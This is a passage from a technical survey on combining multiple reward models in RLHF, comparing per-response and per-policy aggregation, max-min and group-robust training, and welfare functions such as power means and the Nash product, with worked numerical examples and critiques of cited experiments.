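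The weighted mean gives the same score whether it is applied before or after averaging over responses, because it is linear. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, one with reward vector u and the other with v. Under an aggregation rule f, the per-policy score is f((u + v)/2) and the per-response score is (f(u) + f(v))/2. If f is continuous, these agree for every u and v only if f is a weighted sum plus a constant. Any other continuous rule scores some policies differently in the two orders, although both orders may still favor the same policy in a given case.

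*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with nearly the same structure. An agent can choose an action that favors one objective, an action that favors the other, or a compromise, and the rule scores a pair of returns by their product. The product is 9 for either extreme and 16 for the compromise, so the compromise is best if the agent applies the rule to each outcome. An even mix of the extremes has average returns whose product is 25, so the mix is best if the agent applies the rule to the averages. (Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) would give these figures.) A weighted sum selects one of the extremes.

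Every per-response rule shares the blend's limitation that, without a penalty, always giving the highest-scoring response is among the best policies. GX-Chen and colleagues show how restrictive this is with an example in which several heads each give 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. A per-response rule that treats the heads alike must give all of those answers the same score, so always repeating one of them scores as well on average as giving each equally often.

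### Which order fits

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, connect the choice of order to when people experience the effects. A patient goes through a treatment once, so it makes sense to judge each possible outcome before averaging. A company that processes many videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and delay, so it can average first.

The better order depends largely on what the reward heads stand for. If they measure helpfulness and safety, the per-response order seems right, since a needless refusal to one user doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another. If they stand for groups of people who each see their own answers, a group's experience is an average over many conversations, and the coin flip gives both groups more than C does. But this case for the coin flip is weaker for someone who asks about assisted dying only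 once. They have an even chance of getting an answer they consider worthless, and may not be comforted that others in their group did better. And if everyone reads the same text, such as a published summary, no other response can compensate the group that dislikes it.

Mertens and colleagues argue that several timescales can matter at once. Their example is a company that assigns three workers to three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. A high dose in one day can injure a worker, but so can a month or several months of smaller doses, and optimizing for one of these timescales leads to different schedules from optimizing for another. They see the lack of methods for handling all of them together as a gap in the field. Kim and colleagues cover part of it with an objective of the form

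G(E_π[F(r(y))]),

where F applies to each outcome and G to the averages. A developer could use F to subtract points from any response that is unsafe, and G to protect the group with the lowest average.

In most training objectives, E_π averages over prompts as well as over the policy's responses to each one. A policy could then satisfy the per-policy minimum by always siding with group 1 on assisted dying and with group 2 on some equally common question. Neither group would be worse off on average, but anyone who asked about assisted dying would see only A. A developer who wants both views on each question has to apply the rule to each prompt separately.

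### Why averages are harder to train on

Per-policy rules are not difficult in principle. The averages are linear in the policy's probabilities, so if f is concave, as the minimum is, the objective is concave in those probabilities too. The trouble comes from estimating it. Writing v_k for head k's average reward, the gradient of the objective is

Σ_k g_k ∇E_π[r_k(y)], where g_k = ∂f/∂v_k.

Training therefore follows a weighted sum at each moment, but the weights g_k depend on the policy's current averages. Under the minimum, for example, all the weight goes to whichever group is worse off. Kim and colleagues call this a global problem. The value of one response depends on everything else the policy does, so the algorithm can't improve its choices one at a time.

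The trainer has to estimate the averages from sampled responses. For the coin flip, the lower of the two groups' true averages is 0.5. With a single response, one group's estimate is 1 and the other's is 0, so the minimum is always 0. With eight responses, A and B usually don't come up equally often, and the lower estimate is 0.36 on average. C gives 0.45 in every sample, and the coin flip's lower estimate needs about 64 responses to reach that on average. A trainer that took the minimum of estimates from eight responses per prompt would therefore rate C above the coin flip, and the two orders would no longer give different rankings.

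GX-Chen and colleagues cite this bias as a reason to look for other objectives. They mention two-timescale methods as one remedy, but these complicate the algorithm.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid differentiating the nonlinear rule by turning it into a series of weighted sums:

1. The developer chooses a target set of acceptable reward vectors, such as all those that give each group at least 0.5.
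2. The algorithm trains a policy on a blend and estimates its reward vector.
3. It averages the vectors from all rounds so far and finds the nearest point in the target set.
4. The direction from the average to that point supplies the weights for the next blend.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the algorithm returns an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

In the running example without a penalty, equal weights leave A and B tied, so suppose the first round produces "always A", with the vector (1, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5). Reaching it requires more reward only for group 2, so the next blend puts all its weight on that group and produces "always B". The two vectors average (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set, so the algorithm returns the coin flip, which neither round's weighted sum could have singled out. In general, Xiong and Singh prove that if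 the data cover every objective well, the mixture's distance from the target set approaches the smallest possible distance as the number of rounds and the amount of data grow.

Training a new language model in every round would take a lot of compute, so the practical version trains one policy per reward and in each round combines these policies with the geometric-mean formula. It runs for seven rounds and estimates each reward vector from 100 training samples. Instead of returning a mixture, it averages the directions from successive rounds and uses the average as the weights for a single combined policy.

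A single combined policy can be enough when there is a KL penalty. If f is concave and the objective is f(v) − β KL(π‖π_ref), the best policy is also the best policy for an ordinary blend whose weights are the values of g_k at the optimum. The difficulty is finding those weights, which depend on the reference policy. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, an equal blend leaves that ratio unchanged. At β = 0.1, the per-policy minimum instead leads to 50% A and 50% B, as would a blend with weights of about 0.39 and 0.61. If the averages cover all prompts, the same weights apply to every prompt, so the per-policy rule amounts to choosing better weights for one overall blend.

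Xiong and Singh tested the practical version on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. In one set of tests, they used a rule between the mean and the minimum and measured how far each policy's reward vector was from the target set. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, the distance was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for the geometric mean with fixed weights. For harmlessness and humor, the two distances were almost equal, at 0.720 and 0.723.

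A third policy, trained directly on the nonlinear reward, did far worse, with distances of 1.314 and 1.970. This is weak evidence against direct training, because training combined the rewards for each response separately, while the test measured averages over the whole policy. The researchers also replaced the policy's negative rewards with zero, because the rule needs nonnegative numbers, and they suspect this removed much of the training signal.

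They also compared projection with an existing max-min method, judging each by the lower of its two average rewards. Projection scored higher on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 versus −0.135), but the max-min method scored higher on harmlessness and humor (1.146 versus 1.097).

### Keeping the heads apart until use

A developer who cannot settle on a rule may prefer to train for many trade-offs and choose among them later. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, an early way to do this for large models. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters using whatever weights the user wanted. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, the outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging parameters is close to averaging logits, which gives approximately a geometric mean of the separate policies.

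This approximation can be poor. In Xiong and Singh's tests on harmlessness and helpfulness, the soup was slightly closer to the target than the geometric mean at equal weights (0.078 against 0.103). At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the soup was much farther away (0.666 against 0.079). Running a soup takes little compute, since the averaged model is no larger than a single copy, but soups offer only the trade-offs that weighted sums do, and only approximately.

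Another approach is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input. A user can then change the weights at any time, and the developer needs only one network. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in such policies. First, rewards cancel during training. In their continuous-control benchmarks, gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding up the objectives early shrank the training signal by 60% to 65%. Second, the policy may behave in much the same cautious way whatever weights the user chooses.

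Their method, D³PO, calculates a separate PPO loss for each objective, including PPO's limit on the size of each update, and only then applies the weights. It also adds a term that makes the policy's behavior differ more when the weights differ more. On simulated control tasks, D³PO produced broader and better sets of trade-offs than earlier methods, with up to 99% fewer parameters than methods that store many policies. But the objective is still a weighted sum. In the running example without a penalty, A is optimal at every weight on group 1 above 0.5, so a term that required different behavior at 0.6 and 0.9 would make the policy worse at one of them.

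Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization. Tchebycheff scalarization is a per-policy rule that multiplies the amount by which each group's average falls short of an ideal value by the group's weight, then makes the largest result as small as possible. Suppose the ideal is 1 for both groups, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy gives A with probability p. The weighted shortfalls are then 0.6(1 − p) and 0.4p, and the larger one is smallest when p = 0.6. The rule therefore selects 60% A and 40% B, which no weighted sum can single out. Kubo and colleagues prove that, with the smooth version, each choice of positive weights leads to a single reward vector on the Pareto front, and that this vector changes continuously with the weights.

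Training on this rule means repeatedly optimizing the policy for a blend of the rewards with the current weights g_k. Each step has a KL penalty, but it measures drift from the previous step's policy instead of the original reference, so it slows each change without keeping the final policy away from the Pareto front. Language-model developers may want to keep the fixed reference, since it holds the policy near text that the reward models can score reliably. The convergence proof covers finite tables of states and actions, and the neural-network version has been tested only on control tasks. Across eight of these, it had the best average rank on hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of reward vectors its policies dominate.

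PRISM, Liang and colleagues' method for adding up the logits of separate policies, also lets the user change the weights. It has one positive policy for each reward and a shared negative policy. Each policy is a learned prefix to the same language model, which runs with all the prefixes in parallel at each word.

They present this as an alternative to mixing rewards, but their derivation starts from a mixed reward. In the notation used here, the objective is

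E_π[Σ α_k r_k(y) − γ ψ(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with Σ α_k − γ = 1.

The function ψ is large whenever any one of the rewards is low, and γ sets the strength of this extra penalty. The solution is

π*(y) ∝ Π_k π_k(y)^(α_k) / π_neg(y)^γ,

where π_neg is the policy that training on ψ alone would produce. For given weights, PRISM therefore aims at the optimum of a nonlinear per-response rule, a weighted sum with a deduction for failing on anything. It can favor a compromise that a plain blend would reject, but only if the deduction is large. Suppose ψ is the lowest reward with its sign reversed, and the α_k keep the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. C then overtakes A only if γ is above 0.5. In their tests of adjustable weights, Liang and colleagues set γ to 0.05.

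Their main comparison used science questions and combined two benchmarks. The overall score averaged the percentage of answers in the requested format, the percentage that were correct, and the percentage that were both.

| Base model | PRISM | Strongest competing method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 62.7 | 45.0 (GDPO) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69.3 | 68.7 (GRPO on a plain sum) |

About two-thirds of PRISM's large lead on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model comes directly from the format score, and only 6% from the accuracy score. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, the model trained with PRISM used the right format 81% of the time and the one trained with GDPO 26%, while their accuracies were 33.0% and 28.4%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM's GPQA accuracy was 31.9%, below the untrained model's 33.9%. The paper reports an 8.0-point lead for a third model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, but this appears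 to include an arithmetic error. The printed GPQA average is 58.5, but the three percentages it is based on average 47.6, which would reduce the lead to 2.6 points.

The separate policies may matter more than the deduction for failures. On a tool-calling benchmark, removing the negative policy lowered one measure of accuracy from 36.2% to 34.8%, and replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered it to 34.4%. These differences are small, but they suggest that PRISM's advantage over a plain sum comes at least partly from easier optimization. The adjustable weights also worked as intended. In a test with rewards for correctness, format and length of reasoning, the result on each measure was best when its reward had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25 each.

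## Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

Max-min training sets the weights automatically, whereas a policy that takes weights as an input needs someone to choose them. It gives all the weight to the group with the lowest average reward, until another group has the lowest. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They took it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, under which a society should make the utility of its worst-off member as high as possible.

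### What pooling costs a small group

The paper starts with the pooled reward model. If group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons and prefers y to y′ with probability p_u, the pooled model fits best when it predicts the weighted average, Σ η_u p_u. In the assisted-dying example, 73% of group 1 and 27% of group 2 choose A over B, so the pooled prediction is 55%, which matches neither group.

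Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error. They assume that rewards are linear in known features of a response, with feature vectors no longer than D. If φ holds the parameters of the pooled reward and φ_u those of group u's own reward, then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε_u (1 − η_u) / (4D).

The factor ε_u measures how unusual group u's preferences are. It compares group u's distance from some other group with the largest distance between that other group and anyone else. With only two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.46 for A against B. The numerator is 0.46 × 0.6 = 0.28 for group 2 and 0.46 × 0.4 = 0.18 for group 1. A group therefore has a larger guaranteed error if its preferences are distinctive and its share of the data is small.

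The error also affects the policy. A second bound shows that the alignment gap is at least a constant times (ε_u(1 − η_u))² / (β²D²). The alignment gap is how much better a group would do, after subtracting the KL penalty, with a policy trained on its own reward. The printed theorem does not square ε_u(1 − η_u), but the proof squares the first bound, so the true guarantee is weaker than the stated one.

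The paper calls this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But the benchmark is a policy made for one group alone, and any policy that serves two opposed groups will fall short of it. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the 60/40 blend of the heads leaves group 1 about 0.12 short of what its own policy would achieve and group 2 about 0.75 short. The max-min policy still leaves both groups short, by about 0.40 each.

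### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

The method needs a reward model for each group, and often nobody has recorded who belongs to which. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting models when some of the relevant information is hidden:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
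3. It refits each reward model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose someone judges ten pairs like A and B and agrees with group 1 on seven of them. Each of those seven choices is e times as likely under group 1's reward as under group 2's, and each of the other three is 1/e times as likely. Together, the ten choices are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under group 1's reward, so the method assigns the person to group 1. The assignment is "hard" because each person belongs to only one group. It requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one.

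The policy objective is

max over π of min_u E_π[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation covers both prompts and responses, so this is a per-policy rule. Training estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, makes one PPO update for the group with the lowest, and repeats. In the running example, an update for group 1 makes A more likely and leaves group 2 with the lower average reward, so the next update favors B. If the steps are small, each group gets about half of them. A group's share of the updates acts as its weight, so the policy settles near the one that an equal blend would produce.

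### What the experiments compare

The first experiment used GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the preferences, liked positive reviews, and a minority, which supplied the other 20%, liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF with a pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case because one review can please both groups, whereas no answer on assisted dying can both support and oppose a change in the law.

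The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. GPT-4 followed opposing instructions, such as to prefer answers that a schoolchild could understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Expectation-maximization sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. Real people's preferences are rarely so consistent or so far apart.

For the first pair of groups, the researchers varied the ratio of users and measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

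| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage comes early. At 2:1 the pooled model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. Each cell below gives the win rate by the first group's standard, then by the second's. The second group is the minority in the 10:1 column.

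| Preferences | Max-min | Pooled model, 1:1 | Pooled model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert-level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The evaluation used 50 prompts, so the standard error is about 7 points for a single win rate and about 10 for the difference between two. None of the minority's losses at 10:1 is convincing by itself, but all three are between 10 and 15 points, which makes them somewhat more convincing together. However, the max-min reward models appear to have been trained on an even split of users, so 1:1 is the fairer comparison. At 1:1, max-min is ahead in all six cases, but by less than 3 points in five of them.

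A more basic problem is that the baseline was a pooled model, so the max-min policy differs from it both in having separate heads and in how it combines them. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a policy on the average of the learned heads, so the results can't show that taking the minimum helped. With two groups of equal standing, an equal blend might have done just as well, as it does in the running example.

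Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, come closer to isolating the effect of the rule because they combine the same group rewards in different ways. Their groups are countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in another. The policy takes a survey question and either ranks the possible answers or gives a probability for each. A group's reward measures how closely the policy's output matches a prediction of the group's answers. They take the minimum group reward separately for each response.

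On the ranking task, maximizing the minimum reward gave the worst-off group a higher score than maximizing the average did, with all three models on both datasets. The gain was between 0.003 and 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean score across groups was lower in three of the six cases, by as much as 0.075. On the probability task, the worst-off group scored slightly lower under the minimum in three of the four cases with the two larger models. The choice of rule may have mattered so little there because a response that spreads its probability over the options is already a compromise.

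The researchers' own rule raises a group's weight when its past scores are low but never drops any group's weight to zero. It beat the strict minimum on the worst-off group's score in most comparisons, and in the best case it raised that score by 28% over the average. The strict minimum probably did worse at its own goal partly because each update learns from only one group.

### Small groups get poor reward models

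Max-min training is supposed to protect minorities, but it relies on a reward model fitted to the minority's own comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Smaller minorities scored worse under max-min training, and the two groups' scores became nearly equal only when the minority share reached roughly 20%.

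The explanation is mostly sample size. With linear rewards, the error bound for a group's reward shrinks like 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplied 1% of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, its bound is ten times as large as one based on the whole dataset.

Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to let the groups share what they have in common. Both groups may like correct answers, for example, and everybody's comparisons can help a model learn to recognize those. In their design, group u's parameters are

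θ_u = B w_u,

where B is a matrix of traits learned from all the comparisons and w_u says how much each trait matters to the group. In the network, B is a shared layer, and each group has one output on top of it. A small group's data then only has to settle a few weights. The paper states an error bound that depends on the total number of comparisons alone. That seems too good to be true, since a group with almost no comparisons would leave its own weights nearly undetermined.

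The researchers tested the design on film reviews and on grade-school math. In the math task, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, the minority mostly wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones, and both groups put some weight on correctness. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate heads | Reviews, shared layer | Math, separate heads | Math, shared layer |
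|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math, so the shared layer recovered a good part of the loss when the minority was small. On math, separate heads did better when the minority share was 15% or more. Their score was lower at 5% than at 1%. More minority data shouldn't lower the score, so the results may vary a lot from run to run.

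On film reviews with a 1% minority, max-min with separate heads gave the majority a score of 0.445, compared with 0.848 under the true rewards and 0.693 with the shared layer. A poor reward model for the minority may therefore have lowered the majority's score a good deal, though the majority did badly at the other ratios too.

A third test used dialogue, with a majority that cared mostly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. The majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, the shared layer raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Because the lowest score fell, the policy got worse by the max-min standard, although the researchers present the minority's gain as a success.

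### The same rule without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.) Instead of the average DPO loss, training minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over π of max_g L_DPO(π, D_g),

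where D_g is group g's data. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, raises the weight of that person's group according to the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. A correction for group size stops large groups from dominating merely because the algorithm draws their comparisons more often. For convex losses, the researchers prove that the distance from the best worst-case loss shrinks like 1/√T after T steps.

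Ramesh and colleagues' policy also receives the group's label in the prompt, so it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2 without making either group worse off. In their analysis, the ideal policy is therefore the same under the worst-case objective as under the ordinary one. The worst-case objective matters only because a real model has limited capacity and data, and may learn some groups' preferences less well than others'.

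They tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. The two groups that needed extra weight were the second and fifth, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list. The researchers attribute this to the base model, which already performed poorly on those two groups. Japan had supplied the most data of the five, so counting annotators wouldn't have shown which groups needed extra weight.

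A high loss doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. If a group's members split 60–40 on every question, a model that predicts the split exactly still has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.37 for a group that splits 88–12. The worst-case objective would keep giving weight to the first group even after the model had learned to predict its preferences as well as possible.

*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) raises a different objection to group-robust weighting. When the losses are equal, the method gives every criterion the same weight, so several criteria that agree can outweigh a single one that conflicts with them, such as safety. The paper instead proposes finding an update that improves all the criteria at once. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can be too conservative, and they include a parameter to balance it against the average.

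### The Rawlsian argument

The best-known philosophical argument for favoring the worst-off is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy in it. He argues that they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. They couldn't assign probabilities to the positions, they would care little about gains above a decent minimum, and other principles would expose them to the risk of an intolerable outcome.

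For language models, the argument is strongest when one group stands to lose something it badly needs, like the poorer students in the college-admissions example. The average reward can rise despite their loss if enough better-off students gain slightly. Someone who didn't know which kind of student they would be might reasonably reject that outcome.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is a poor guide to choices under uncertainty. A person who followed it would turn down a far better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Harsanyi thought that people behind Rawls's veil should maximize average utility if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

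The training objective also differs from Rawls's principle, which concerns a society's basic institutions and people's long-term prospects, measured by things like rights, income and opportunities. A reward model measures how much raters like an answer. The group with the lowest score may be poor or badly treated, but it may equally be a comfortable group that is hard to please, which Rawls gives a developer little reason to favor.

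### A group of one percent

Suppose a third group joins the assisted-dying example. It makes up 1% of the population and is nearly indifferent, scoring A and B at 0.2 and C at 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy for the first two groups alone was an even mix of A and B, which gives each of them 0.5 but gives the third group only 0.2. Since the third group now has the lowest reward under any reasonable policy, the rule maximizes that group's reward, and the policy moves entirely to C. This raises the third group's reward by 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 0.05.

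The policy would move to C even if the first two groups valued C at only 0.31, so that 99% of people lost 0.19 each. It would also move if the third group scored C at 0.201, a gain of a thousandth of a point. Under the blend, with weights proportional to population, the new group changes almost nothing. At β = 0.1, A goes from 74% to 73% and C from 16% to 17%.

Adding 0.5 to all of the third group's scores makes them 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Its preferences don't change, and its members still choose C over A 52% of the time. But the group is no longer the worst off, so the policy goes back to the even mix of A and B. Whether 1% of people control the policy or have no influence on it therefore depends on a constant that the data don't determine.

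A KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the third group's original scores lead to 21% A, 21% B and 58% C, because the group's preferences are weak relative to the penalty. At β = 0.02, C is back up to 99%. With the higher scores, the group again has no effect at either value of β.

The example also reveals a problem with a theoretical result in *SharedRep-RLHF*. To estimate how much data the max-min objective needs, Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal policy is most spread out. In the example, that is the third group. Adding 0.5 to its scores doesn't change its ideal policy, but it moves the group from worst off to best off. The identification therefore can't hold in general unless something else fixes the zero point of each group's scores.

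Drawing the groups differently can have the same effect as shifting the scores. If the developer runs expectation-maximization with two groups instead of three, the small group is merged into one of the larger ones and hardly affects its average. The policy then returns to roughly an even mix. Splitting a group in two makes no difference under a population-weighted average as long as the heads are accurate, but it can matter under max-min because either new group could be the worst-off. If a group isn't split, its average may hide members who are doing badly.

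### Measuring from a baseline

One reply is to measure each group's scores against its own baseline instead of comparing raw scores. Adding a constant to a group's scores then raises its baseline by the same amount, so the difference does not change. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property of regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, though it is about preference learning in general rather than groups of people.

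The choice of baseline matters a lot. The table shows four versions of max-min applied to the three-group example, without a KL penalty and with a uniform reference policy where a version needs one.

| What the rule compares | A | B | C | Does adding 0.5 to the third group's scores matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Gain over the reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | No |
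| Shortfall from the group's best response | 50% | 50% | 0% | No |
| The same shortfall, as a share of the group's range | 26% | 26% | 48% | No |

If each group's reward is measured as a gain over the reference policy, any change that makes one group worse off is rejected. The first two groups gain from less C and the third from more, so no change can benefit all three, and the policy stays the same. This might suit a developer who trusts the reference policy, but it also preserves any biases that policy has.

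Measuring the shortfall works best here. The third group can never be more than 0.1 below its best response, while the even mix leaves the other two 0.5 below theirs, so a nearly indifferent group can't control the result. The weakness is that this method gives more weight to strong preferences, whether or not they are real. If the third group's scores were six times as far apart, C would appear in 15% of replies. Long training on a few dozen comparisons can inflate a head's scores, so the groups with the least data may appear to have the strongest preferences.

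Dividing by each group's range removes that problem but, like normalizing each reward, amplifies weak preferences. A group with only a slight preference now gets its favorite in almost half of all replies.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also judge each group by its own standard, comparing the average utility the policy delivers to that group with the average utility of the group's best fixed mix of responses. The policy takes the group as an input, so it can respond differently to each one, and the guarantee covers all groups at once, even if they overlap. The method needs only one comparison from each user. With both people's coffee ratings and synthetic ratings from language models, it reduced the shortfall against that best mix in every group tested.

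None of these baselines makes up for missing data. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons required grows only slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so the dataset must be about twenty times as large if that share is 1% as it would be at 20%. Oversampling small groups would require fewer comparisons overall. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats whose feedback to collect next as a welfare question in its own right, and decides it by how much the feedback would improve the training data for different kinds of people.

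## Welfare functions between the average and the minimum

In the three-group example, 1% of people can decide the outcome under the minimum but have almost no influence under the average. Many rules fall between these two. A welfare function is any formula that combines the rewards of all groups into one number, and some families of these functions have a parameter that moves the rule gradually from the average to the minimum.

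### Two families of rules

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fit a reward model to each person and combine the scores for each response. With weights added, their formula is

R_α = (1/α) log[Σ w_k exp(α r_k)],

with the weighted average as the case α = 0. As α falls toward minus infinity, R_α approaches the minimum, and as α rises toward infinity, it approaches the maximum. Hahami and colleagues' formula for uncertain reward models is the same rule with α = −1/c. With heads for groups of people, a negative α favors responses that leave no group far behind.

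With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the assisted-dying example gives these results:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| −5 | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| −1 | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| 0 (average) | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0.4% |

Park and colleagues chose this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. In plain words, and with equal weights, they are:

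- Monotonicity: if one group's reward rises and no other group's falls, the score rises.
- Symmetry: swapping two groups' rewards leaves the score unchanged.
- Continuity: a tiny change in a reward cannot make the score jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: a group that values two responses equally has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Translation independence: adding the same number to everybody's rewards leaves the ranking unchanged.
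- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not lower the score.

The last axiom fails when α is positive, because the rule then ranks rewards of 1 and 0 above two rewards of 0.5. The minimum violates the fourth axiom. If a third group scores A, B and C at −1, all three responses have a minimum of −1 and tie, although that group has no preference among them. At any finite α, the ranking would depend only on the other two groups' rewards.

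The second family consists of weighted power means, which Xiong and Singh use in their projection method:

M_p = (Σ w_k r_k^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The power mean is the weighted average at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. At p = 0, it is the weighted product Π r_k^(w_k), also called the Nash product after John Nash's work on bargaining. Power means satisfy scale independence instead of translation independence, so multiplying everybody's rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. They also require nonnegative rewards, which reward models don't guarantee.

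Both axioms concern changes that affect all groups alike. Changing only one group's rewards can have the same effect on the ranking as changing its weight. In the first family, adding a constant c to the group's rewards is equivalent to multiplying its weight by exp(αc). In the second, multiplying the rewards by λ is equivalent to multiplying the weight by λ^p.

Park and colleagues mention a version of the product that is unaffected by either change because it first subtracts each group's lowest reward. But the lowest reward depends on which responses are available. Suppose the developer adds a response that nobody would choose, which group 1 scores at 0.45 and group 2 at −4. Group 2's gains are now 4 from A, 5 from B and 4.45 from C, so its objection to A counts for little, and the best response changes from C to A.

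### The Nash product in the example

Like the minimum, the Nash product selects C per response and a mix of A and B per policy. To find the mix, suppose the policy gives A with probability q and B otherwise, so group 1's average reward is q and group 2's is 1 − q. The logarithm of the product is

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q).

The slope of the product's logarithm, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6. The product is then 0.51, compared with 0.45 for C, and moving some probability to C would lower it. Each group therefore gets its preferred answer in a share of replies equal to its weight. The same holds for any number of groups if each group values only its own preferred answer.

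For other values of p below 1, the ratio of A to B is (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1−p)), which gives the following results without a KL penalty:

| p | Best policy, per response | Best policy, per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | Always A | Always A |
| 0.5 | Always C | 69% A, 31% B |
| 0 (Nash product) | Always C | 60% A, 40% B |
| −1 | Always C | 55% A, 45% B |
| −∞ (minimum) | Always C | 50% A, 50% B |

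The proportional split depends on C being a poor compromise. If C were worth 0.55 to each group, maximizing the per-policy product would give C 89% of the time and A 11%. The split is fairly robust to a KL penalty. Maximizing the logarithm of the product with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference gives 51% A, 34% B and 15% C, so A is still about one and a half times as common as B, compared with more than seven times under the blend.

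The product also gives small groups less influence than the minimum does. When the nearly indifferent 1% joins the example, the per-policy product stays at 60% A and 40% B, whereas the minimum moves entirely to C. If the 1% instead care a great deal, with a reward of 1 from C and 0 from A or B, the product gives C in 10% of replies, the minimum in 48%, and the average in none. Ten percent is far more than the group's share of the population, but the other two groups lose little from C.

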